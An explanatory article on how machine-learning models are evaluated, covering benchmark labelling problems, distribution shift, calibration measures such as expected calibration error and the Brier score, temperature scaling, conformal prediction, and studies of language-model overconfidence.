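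The 73% set most closely matched the original images, which had 71% agreement in the same exercise, but models still did much worse on it, so agreement can't be the only difference. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point to the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one correct label, but many pictures show several objects, and a model that names one of the others is marked wrong. When they retested 315 models and accepted any valid label, the drop in accuracy shrank from 6–14 percentage points to 0–11, and it was below one point for 78 models.

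Anzaku and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels, because 48% of the new pictures have more than one valid label, against 16% of the old ones. However, different teams relabelled the two sets, and an earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%, so some of the contrast may come from the relabelling. They also cite a reanalysis that attributed the drop to statistical bias in the rebuilding and left a drop of only 3.6% unexplained. The models were probably less fragile than the original result suggested, but a score that depends this much on labelling and cleaning is still a poor predictor of how a model will perform with a camera in use. If the makers of a pedestrian detector drop every image on which their labellers disagree about whether a shape is a person, they won't test the detector on such shapes, which it will still encounter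 on the road.

### Labels that cover several things

A test can also miss a condition that is in the data if the label for it is too broad. Medical imaging researchers call this hidden stratification. Suppose a hospital labels 100 chest X-rays "collapsed lung", and 80 of them come from patients who already have a chest drain, a tube visible in the image. A model can do well by finding the tube. If it flags 78 of those 80 images and 8 of the 20 without a drain, it finds 86% of collapsed lungs overall but only 40% in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

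SMIRK's developers could score partly visible pedestrians separately because their data recorded which pedestrians were partly out of frame. The lung records contain only "collapsed lung", so to score images with chest drains separately, someone would have to think of the drains and go through the images again.

Where data include group labels, they can show large differences in accuracy between groups. A model that Koh and colleagues trained to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic was right on 92.2% of comments on average, but on 56.0% in the worst of 16 groups defined by demographic.

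Biologists find hidden subtypes when they discover that one species is really several. In 2025 they described a new porcupine, *Coendou vossi*, after revising a group of species previously called *C. quichua*. Paez Salamanca reports that when conservation workers in Colombia gave ChatGPT a picture of one, it answered with the old name. That answer would have counted as correct on a test set with the old labels.

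### The passage of time

The porcupine is also an example of a record going out of date. GPT-5.2 tended to do worse on recently described species. After Paez Salamanca adjusted for the number of public photographs, this tendency remained for mammals and reptiles but not for amphibians, birds and fishes.

Koh and colleagues measured the effect of time on a model that recognises types of land use and building in satellite images. They trained it on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. In the region where it did worst, its accuracy was 32.3%. To find out whether the newer images were harder, they replaced some of the old training images with new ones and tested again on the later period. Accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%, so most of the difference must come from the age of the training data. The accuracy gap between regions also appeared only when the model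 was tested on later years.

This comparison needs labelled data from the new conditions. Many studies instead compare a model's score on familiar data with its score on unfamiliar data, which mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with the effect of a difference in difficulty. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to count. A model trained on European fields may do badly in North America because the plants are unfamiliar or because the task is harder there for any model. Koh and colleagues separated the two effects in the same way as for the satellite images. The wheat model scored 63.3% on North American fields when its training set included some North American images, and 49.6% when it did not.

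The satellite and wheat images are two of the ten data sets in WILDS, a collection for studying naturally occurring shifts. Performance fell on all ten. A tumour detector scored 93.2% on tissue slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on slides from another hospital, though this comparison does not control for the difficulty of the slides. Three training methods meant to make models robust generally did no better than ordinary training. The exception was the comment classifier, for which one method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

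But Koh and colleagues included a data set in WILDS only if the shift substantially reduced performance. They left out several data sets with real shifts but no such drop, including one on recognising objects from a car in different locations. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can substantially reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. Its figures also come from networks that were standard around 2020, many of which have since been replaced by larger models.

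### Whether better test scores carry over

Although every model lost accuracy on the rebuilt test sets, the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues give a simple mathematical picture of how this could happen. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on it is

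Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If σ² = 1 and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5, a classifier that scored 90% now scores 82%, and one that scored 70% now scores 57%. The weaker classifier falls further, but the order stays the same. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

The relation should fail when one model is better than another at photographs but worse at drawings. This can't happen in the picture, where each classifier has only one skill, but it can happen with real models, particularly if they learned from different data.

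Results for more recent models fit this. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model that learns from unlabelled pictures and compares it with eight others under the same procedure. All nine still score 7.0 to 9.5 percentage points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet set than on the original. The table gives the accuracy (%) of four of these models on the original and rebuilt sets, a set of stylised versions of the same objects, and ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

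| Model | Original ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | Stylised versions | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

The models rank in the same order in the first three columns, but on ObjectNet, Web-DINO moves from last place to second. The top two models are 0.4 points apart on the original images and 10.6 points apart on ObjectNet. The original score therefore predicts performance well on a close copy of the test, but it can fail to predict large differences between models on a more distant test. Koh and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which a method that made models more robust on a standard image benchmark consistently made them less robust on satellite images.

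Biologists disagree about how much weight to put on such scores. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in PLOS Biology, that researchers routinely use test scores to claim that a model will work elsewhere. That claim assumes that the test data vary in the same way as the data in use. They think no test set can be large enough to match that variation for an open-ended task such as finding an animal in the wild, where distance, angle, background and other species combine in many ways. They conclude that most, and perhaps all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings.

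The article contains no new measurements, and some of its evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Its most striking figure, the fall from about 97% to about 36% in the camera-trap study, is the worst of the four results from new places, and the article does not mention the 91.3% from Saskatchewan. The rebuilt ImageNet set is also evidence that test scores can rank models well even when they are a poor guide to how accurate each model will be. But another of the article's cases, a study of posture in bird flocks, counts against ranking models by score, because the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

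O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want authors to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want journals to require links to online tools that let readers run a model on their own labelled data, because they regard a test on data from the intended deployment as the only true evaluation. Such a test would have revealed the camera-trap problem in Missouri, though someone would have had to label some local pictures. It would not have helped the bank, which has labels only for the 1,000 loans that the officer granted.

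## How is calibration checked against recorded data?

The bank's model was calibrated on the loans the officer had granted. Engineers can check calibration on the same held-out data they use to measure accuracy. Calibration matters wherever a decision depends on the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera's network has low confidence in its prediction of whether something is in the way.

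Formally, suppose a model gives an answer Ŷ with confidence P̂, and the true answer is Y. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p ) = p for every p between 0 and 1

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases it gives confidence p, it answers a share p correctly. The share it gets right depends on the distribution the cases come from, so a model can be calibrated on its recorded data and lose that calibration when conditions change.

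### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Engineers can't check the definition at every value of p, because confidence can take any value and most values occur once or never in a test set. They therefore sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Suppose the pedestrian detector processes 1,000 test images and uses only three levels of confidence in its answer, which may be "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

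| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 165 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 231 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 372 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The detector's three points all lie slightly below it, so the detector is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three images or three thousand.

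The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · | accuracy_k − confidence_k |

For the detector this is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.032, so its confidence is off by about three percentage points on average. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, so an underconfident detector with accuracies of 0.65, 0.83 and 0.97 in the same three bins would have the same ECE.

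### Why calibration alone is not enough

On a street where 20% of images contain a pedestrian, a detector that outputs a 20% probability for every image is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for deciding when to brake, because its output is the same whether or not a pedestrian is present. ECE does not measure this problem. If the detector in the table had given all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.768, its overall accuracy, its ECE would have fallen from 0.032 to zero.

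Proper scoring rules avoid this. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability it actually believes. The best-known one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected score for stating p is

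q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The plain difference |p − y| looks just as reasonable but is not proper. With a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 gives an expected difference of 0.42 and stating 1 gives 0.30, so a forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

When predictions fall into groups with the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Write p_k for the confidence in group k, a_k for the accuracy in that group and a for the overall accuracy:

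Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second is resolution, which is large when the model's confidence separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. The third depends only on the overall accuracy. For the detector, the parts are 0.0012 − 0.0248 + 0.1782, which gives 0.155. The constant confidence of 0.768 has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0.178, which is worse. Perfect calibration would improve the detector's score only from 0.155 to 0.153.

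The Brier score also has a drawback, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 new questions with four options each, and compared their Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with a confidence of 0.25. Five models scored higher, which is worse, and the paper treats this as a sign of poor calibration. But a model that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25. Only a score above 0.25 is proof of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster's expected score is never higher than that. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

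### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much less well calibrated. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%. They suggest that training is one cause, because it rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct answer. Even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

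Engineers can repair much of this without retraining. Before a network outputs a probability, it computes an unbounded score z, called a logit, and converts it with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Platt scaling inserts two adjustable numbers:

q = σ( a·z + b )

The engineers leave the network as it is and choose a and b to fit the labels in the calibration set, usually by minimising the log loss, another proper scoring rule. Temperature scaling uses one number, T, for a network with any number of possible answers:

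q_k = exp( z_k / T ) / Σ_j exp( z_j / T )

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

If the detector's 1,000 predictions were its calibration data, the best temperature would be about 1.16. This lowers the confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to about 0.59, 0.77 and 0.93, and ECE from 0.032 to about 0.013. The lowest group is still overconfident, because a single number can't correct three gaps separately. The engineers would also have to confirm the improvement on other images, since they chose the temperature to fit these. Resolution stays the same, because the detector still sorts the images into the same three groups.

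In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters instead raised the ECE to 25.49%, because it overfitted the 5,000 calibration images. All these methods assume that the calibration set and the test set come from the same distribution.

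### Bins and noise

A measured ECE depends on the size of the test set and on the choice of bins. Suppose a bin holds 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.95. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the observed accuracy has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 50), or about 0.03, so it could easily be 0.89 or 1.00. For a braking system, an error rate of 11% instead of 5% is a big difference, and 50 cases are too few to rule it out.

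These random gaps do not cancel in the ECE, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. A perfectly calibrated detector with the same three groups of 300, 300 and 400 images would have an ECE of about 0.016 on average, half the 0.032 in the example. The detector in the example is still probably overconfident, because its confidences imply 800 correct answers and it gave 768, a shortfall of 32 when the standard error of the count is about 12.

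Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They generated predictions from a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions each time and 15 bins of equal width, and the usual ECE formula consistently gave large errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are what engineers hope to have. It can also lead engineers to choose the wrong repair method. For ten image networks, choosing the method with the best ECE gave the same choice as a more careful estimate in three cases. The researchers' own measure, which uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, matched the careful estimate's choice in seven.

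Wide bins cause the opposite error. If a bin from 0.70 to 0.80 contains 100 predictions at 0.72 with 78 correct and 100 at 0.78 with 72 correct, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the gap is zero even though every prediction is off by 0.06. Narrower bins would reveal this but contain fewer cases each. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, that as the test set grows, the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so a test set eight times as large would have only twice as many bins. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend bins that contain equal numbers of predictions, which had less bias than bins of equal width.

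The choice of ECE version matters most when comparing models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the ranking of models depends on which version is used, partly because the bias from binning varies with a model's accuracy. It recommends considering accuracy and calibration together, because the same models usually have the best trade-off between the two whichever version is used.

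### Labels on which people disagree

Every number so far depends on the assumption that each case has one correct label. Suppose 100 people look at a blurred shape and 60 of them see a pedestrian, so the majority label is "pedestrian". On a test set of such images, the label is always "pedestrian", so a detector that gives each one a 60% probability of being a pedestrian looks badly underconfident, and one that gives 99% looks almost perfect.

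Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this affects temperature scaling. He used one set of pictures, each labelled by about 51 people, and two sets of sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people on whether one sentence follows from the other. For three networks on each set, he fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the shares of people who chose each answer. He then scored both on held-out examples with a Brier score that compares the network's probabilities with those shares.

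The temperature fitted to majority labels did worse than the one fitted to people's answers in all nine set-ups. This was nearly guaranteed, because the second temperature was chosen to do well on the same measure, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. The Brier score was only 0.002 to 0.003 worse for pictures but 0.045 to 0.134 worse for sentences, where people disagree more. The temperature fitted to people's answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the one fitted to majority labels, so the usual procedure of fitting to majority labels left the networks too confident. The networks were small, with at most 340 million parameters, and the three largest gaps came from networks that were right only 50 to 53% of the time.

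When annotators disagree, the right calibration target depends on the task. Someone at the scene could have established whether the shape in the street was a person, so the detector's probability should be checked against that fact rather than the annotators' votes. For many sentence pairs there is no such fact, and the spread of human answers may be the best available target.

### Groups hidden in the average

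Suppose the detector gives a confidence of 0.80 on each of 500 daytime images and 500 dusk images. It is correct on 475 of the daytime images (an accuracy of 0.95) and 325 of the dusk images (0.65). Together, 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated, but a car that relies on the 0.80 at dusk will get a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Unlike the problem of small bins, this problem remains even if the engineers add more images in the same proportions.

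Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. Groups such as dusk, rain and children may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error as the largest value obtained by multiplying each group's expected calibration error (ECE) by its share of the data. If two groups each have an ECE of 0.15 and contain half the data, the error is 0.075.

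Multicalibration can require more data than plain calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of cases needed to produce a model with calibration error ε grows as 1/ε² for plain calibration, ignoring slowly growing factors. For multicalibration, it grows as 1/ε³ in the worst case, if the list of groups may lengthen as the target error shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Plain calibration needs less data because a model that always forecasts the average outcome satisfies it, so engineers need only enough data to estimate that average.

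For a short, fixed list of groups, the rate remains 1/ε², but the groups can combine in many ways. Ten overlapping conditions such as "dusk" and "rain" divide the images into as many as 1,024 cells, and the simple method, which estimates a frequency for each cell, needs data in every one.

Multicalibration covers only the groups that someone has listed, so it misses unlabelled ones such as the chest drains. Under this definition it also protects small groups poorly, because the error weights each group by its size. If night images are 1% of the data, a calibration gap of 0.50 at night adds only 0.005 to the error. Engineers who care about night driving have to set a much stricter target or measure the night images separately.

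### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities, without changing them, to build a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Suppose biologists want to apply it to a model that identifies species in camera-trap pictures, and they have 99 labelled pictures that the model was not trained on.

1. For each of the 99 pictures, they compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true species. A high score means that the model considered the true species unlikely.
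2. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. The rule for n pictures and a permitted miss rate α is to round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number, and here 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.
3. For a new picture, they include every species whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every species with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.60 to white-tailed deer, 0.25 to mule deer and 0.10 to elk, the set contains the two deer.

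The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks. Assume that the 99 old pictures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true species. In general,

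P( true answer is in the set ) ≥ 1 − α

The argument for conformal prediction does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor model produces larger prediction sets. Conformal coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. It does not measure how much of an operational design domain the test data cover.

The 90% is an average over both the calibration pictures the biologists might have drawn and the new pictures. With one particular set of 99 calibration pictures, the long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 by about one. If a tenth of the new pictures were taken at night, the sets could contain the true species for every daytime picture and for no night picture, and the guarantee would still hold.

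Users would prefer 90% coverage for every input, but no method can guarantee this without further assumptions unless its sets are nearly useless. For any exact image x and any species, such as elk, there could be a world that matches the recorded one except that all images extremely close to x show elk. If that region is small enough, 99 pictures will almost certainly contain none from it, so the data will look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at x in every possible world must therefore include elk in its set for x at least about 90% of the time, even if x obviously shows a cow. The same argument applies to every other species, so the set for x must usually contain nearly all of them.

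Biologists can assume that similar images have similar labels, or they can settle for guarantees that hold for specified groups. For example, running the procedure separately on day and night pictures gives at least 90% coverage in each group. Each group needs its own calibration pictures. The minimum is 9 for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee, but keeping the coverage from varying widely takes many more.

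### Language models on familiar tests

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to each answer option or by asking it to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. Many calibration measurements use MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects that has been public since 2020.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) examines the probabilities that six models assigned to the answer options in MMLU. It compares each model's base version, trained only to predict text, with its chat version, trained further to follow instructions.

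| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Chat accuracy | Chat ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 0.07 | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 0.06 | 79.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 0.04 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 0.04 | 83.2% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 0.06 | 58.1% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 0.10 | 74.5% | 0.25 |

The further training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The training itself added 13 percentage points to the ECE on average, and the chat format added about three more. The researchers also showed each chat model the same answer either as its own reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the model's own, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore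 an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though the experiment included all four options for each question, three of which are always wrong.

Users of commercial models often see only the model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis registered in advance. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where they were right 58.6% of the time, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The puzzle result is based on only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

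To separate difficulty from subject matter, they also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true chance. The models' average stated chance was 34.2% for guesses within 1 year, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little, a pattern that psychologists have long found in people. The five models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

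Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six newer models on MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for a small Qwen3 model. The models used very few of the 101 possible confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. With so few distinct values, most bins are empty, and a small change in the bin edges can move a large share of the answers to another bin. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions, so a confidence of 100 would carry almost no information about whether an answer was correct. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

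The ECE values from these studies aren't directly comparable, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count the confidence in all four options, while the other two teams count only the confidence in the chosen answer. Michael and colleagues also note that the answers to public question sets, such as their science questions, have probably appeared in the models' training data. That would raise accuracy and so could explain some of the underconfidence.

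New questions avoid that problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and kept them private. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had a Brier score of 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Results were far worse on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10%. This selection exaggerates the gap, because the model was more likely to choose problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

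## Does calibration survive a change of conditions?

When a model loses its calibration in new conditions, how easily engineers can repair it depends on what has changed.

### When only the frequency of the outcome changes

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a certain disease. One pattern of blood results appears in 45 of those 100 patients and in 45 of the other 900. A calibrated model therefore gives everyone with this pattern a 50% probability of disease.

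A health service then uses the model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. If the pattern still appears in 45% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, 45 sick people and 495 healthy people have it. The true probability of disease for someone with the pattern is now 45/540, or about 8%, but the model still gives 50%.

This is label shift, and a short formula corrects it. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule gives

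new odds = old odds × (new odds of the disease overall / old odds of the disease overall)

The model's 50% corresponds to odds of 1. The overall odds of disease fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, so the corrected odds are 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12. The same correction applies to every probability the model gives, so the health service needs only the new frequency of the disease.

One can estimate the share π of people who are sick without diagnosing anyone. The pattern appears in 45% of sick people and 5% of healthy people, so it should appear in 0.45π + 0.05(1 − π) of everyone screened. It appears in 5.4% of them, which gives an estimate of π = 1%.

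Both calculations assume that the pattern is as common within each group as it was before. Suppose many of the people screened take a drug that produces the same blood results, so that the pattern appears in 20% of healthy people instead of 5%. Only about 2% of people with the pattern are now sick. The equation for π still uses the 5% rate, so the extra people with the pattern raise its estimate of the share of the population that is sick to 38%. The formula then raises the model's 50% to 85%, further from the correct 2%.

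The correction can also introduce errors under covariate shift. If the people screened are younger, the disease may be rarer only because fewer of them have the pattern, while people with the pattern are as likely to be sick as before. The model's 50% is then correct, and the formula would wrongly cut it to 8%. The health service therefore has to know why the disease is rarer as well as how rare it is.

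### Calibration on distorted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They trained networks on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted data. They distorted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. For a data set about clicks on online adverts, they replaced some of the categories in each record with random ones.

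They compared an unmodified network with several methods for improving its confidence estimates. For temperature scaling, they set the temperature using undistorted data. Dropout repeats each prediction many times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting values. They also tried methods that learn a range of plausible values for each of the network's internal numbers.

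The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
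| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates both worsened as the distortion grew, for every method the team used. Good calibration on undistorted data usually did not carry over to distorted data. Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, though less than an ensemble did. On the advert data, it was worse than no correction.

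Ensembles did best on most measures, although their ECE on the adverts was no better than the unmodified network's. They probably help because networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones. If one network assigns 90% to "cat" and another assigns 90% to "dog", their average assigns neither more than 50%. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' advantage does not come from size alone.

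Even ensembles left large calibration errors. In a test on bacterial DNA that included types of bacteria absent from the training data, fewer than 65% of the answers the best method gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) explains mathematically why a temperature fitted before a shift fails afterwards in networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. In a simplified version of such a network, a prediction with score t has confidence σ(t), where σ converts scores into probabilities. If the network was calibrated before the shift, its accuracy afterwards is σ(κt), where κ depends on how the data have changed. With κ = 0.5, answers with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time. Dividing the scores by a new temperature of 1/κ, here 2, removes the error exactly.

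To find κ, engineers need the network's accuracy in the new conditions, and measuring it normally requires new labels. Bahi tried to estimate the accuracy from unlabelled data. Using this estimate halved the calibration gap on simulated shifts but was unreliable on five real data sets. A single temperature chosen with the true labels restored calibration on all five, so the method was unreliable because it lacked those labels, not because temperature scaling is too simple.

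### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

Blurring a photograph may be a poor substitute for the changes that occur when a model is in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks with natural shifts, including chest X-rays from different patients and scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife pictures from different places. In four tasks, outcome frequencies also changed. They trained 420 models and combined five ways of training with ten ways of recalibrating afterwards.

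Without recalibration, the best training method combined two techniques that discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than 100% for the correct answer, and entropy regularisation rewards it for spreading its probability over several answers. Together they gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those the ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

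The most reliable way to recalibrate a single network was to add some unrelated images to the calibration set. These were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. Temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well under shift as a recent method designed to handle shift, even on medical images, which look nothing like textures. It probably works because high confidence on a texture is unjustified, so the fitted temperature rises and lowers confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images got worse in several tasks.

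The team took foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a broad collection of images, and trained them further on each task. The resulting networks were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images, whichever recalibration method the team used. Based on a separate test, the team attributed this advantage to the earlier training rather than to the size of the network.

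Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further. Temperature scaling worked better under shift when applied to each network before averaging, and better on familiar images when applied to the average. Adding the texture pictures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. Ensembles of networks that started from foundation models gave the best results overall.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three networks that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas Guo and colleagues had reported overconfidence in 2017. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer, an older network, was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to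 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

Under shift, the newer networks went from worse calibrated than the older ones to better calibrated. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the newer networks' expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On artificially distorted images, the newer networks' ECE fell as the distortion increased.

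This does not mean that the newer networks were better at detecting their own errors on harder pictures. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens calibration in an overconfident network and improves it in an underconfident one. Suppose a network's average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 86%. If harder pictures lower its confidence to 74% and its accuracy to 78%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 4, even though the network makes more errors. A larger shift could make it overconfident.

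Recalibration removes this accidental safety margin. Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary pictures raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five distortion levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

All three image studies show that a correction fitted to familiar data can stop helping when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration always worsened with shift, but the networks Hekler and colleagues tested were an exception, at least as measured by ECE. The two 2025 studies also disagree about familiar images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretrained networks were better calibrated on these images too, while Hekler and colleagues found that their newer, heavily pretrained networks were worse. The studies made different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues adapted their networks to each task and compared them with networks trained from scratch. Hekler and colleagues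 used finished ImageNet networks, only three in each group, and did not test what caused the underconfidence.

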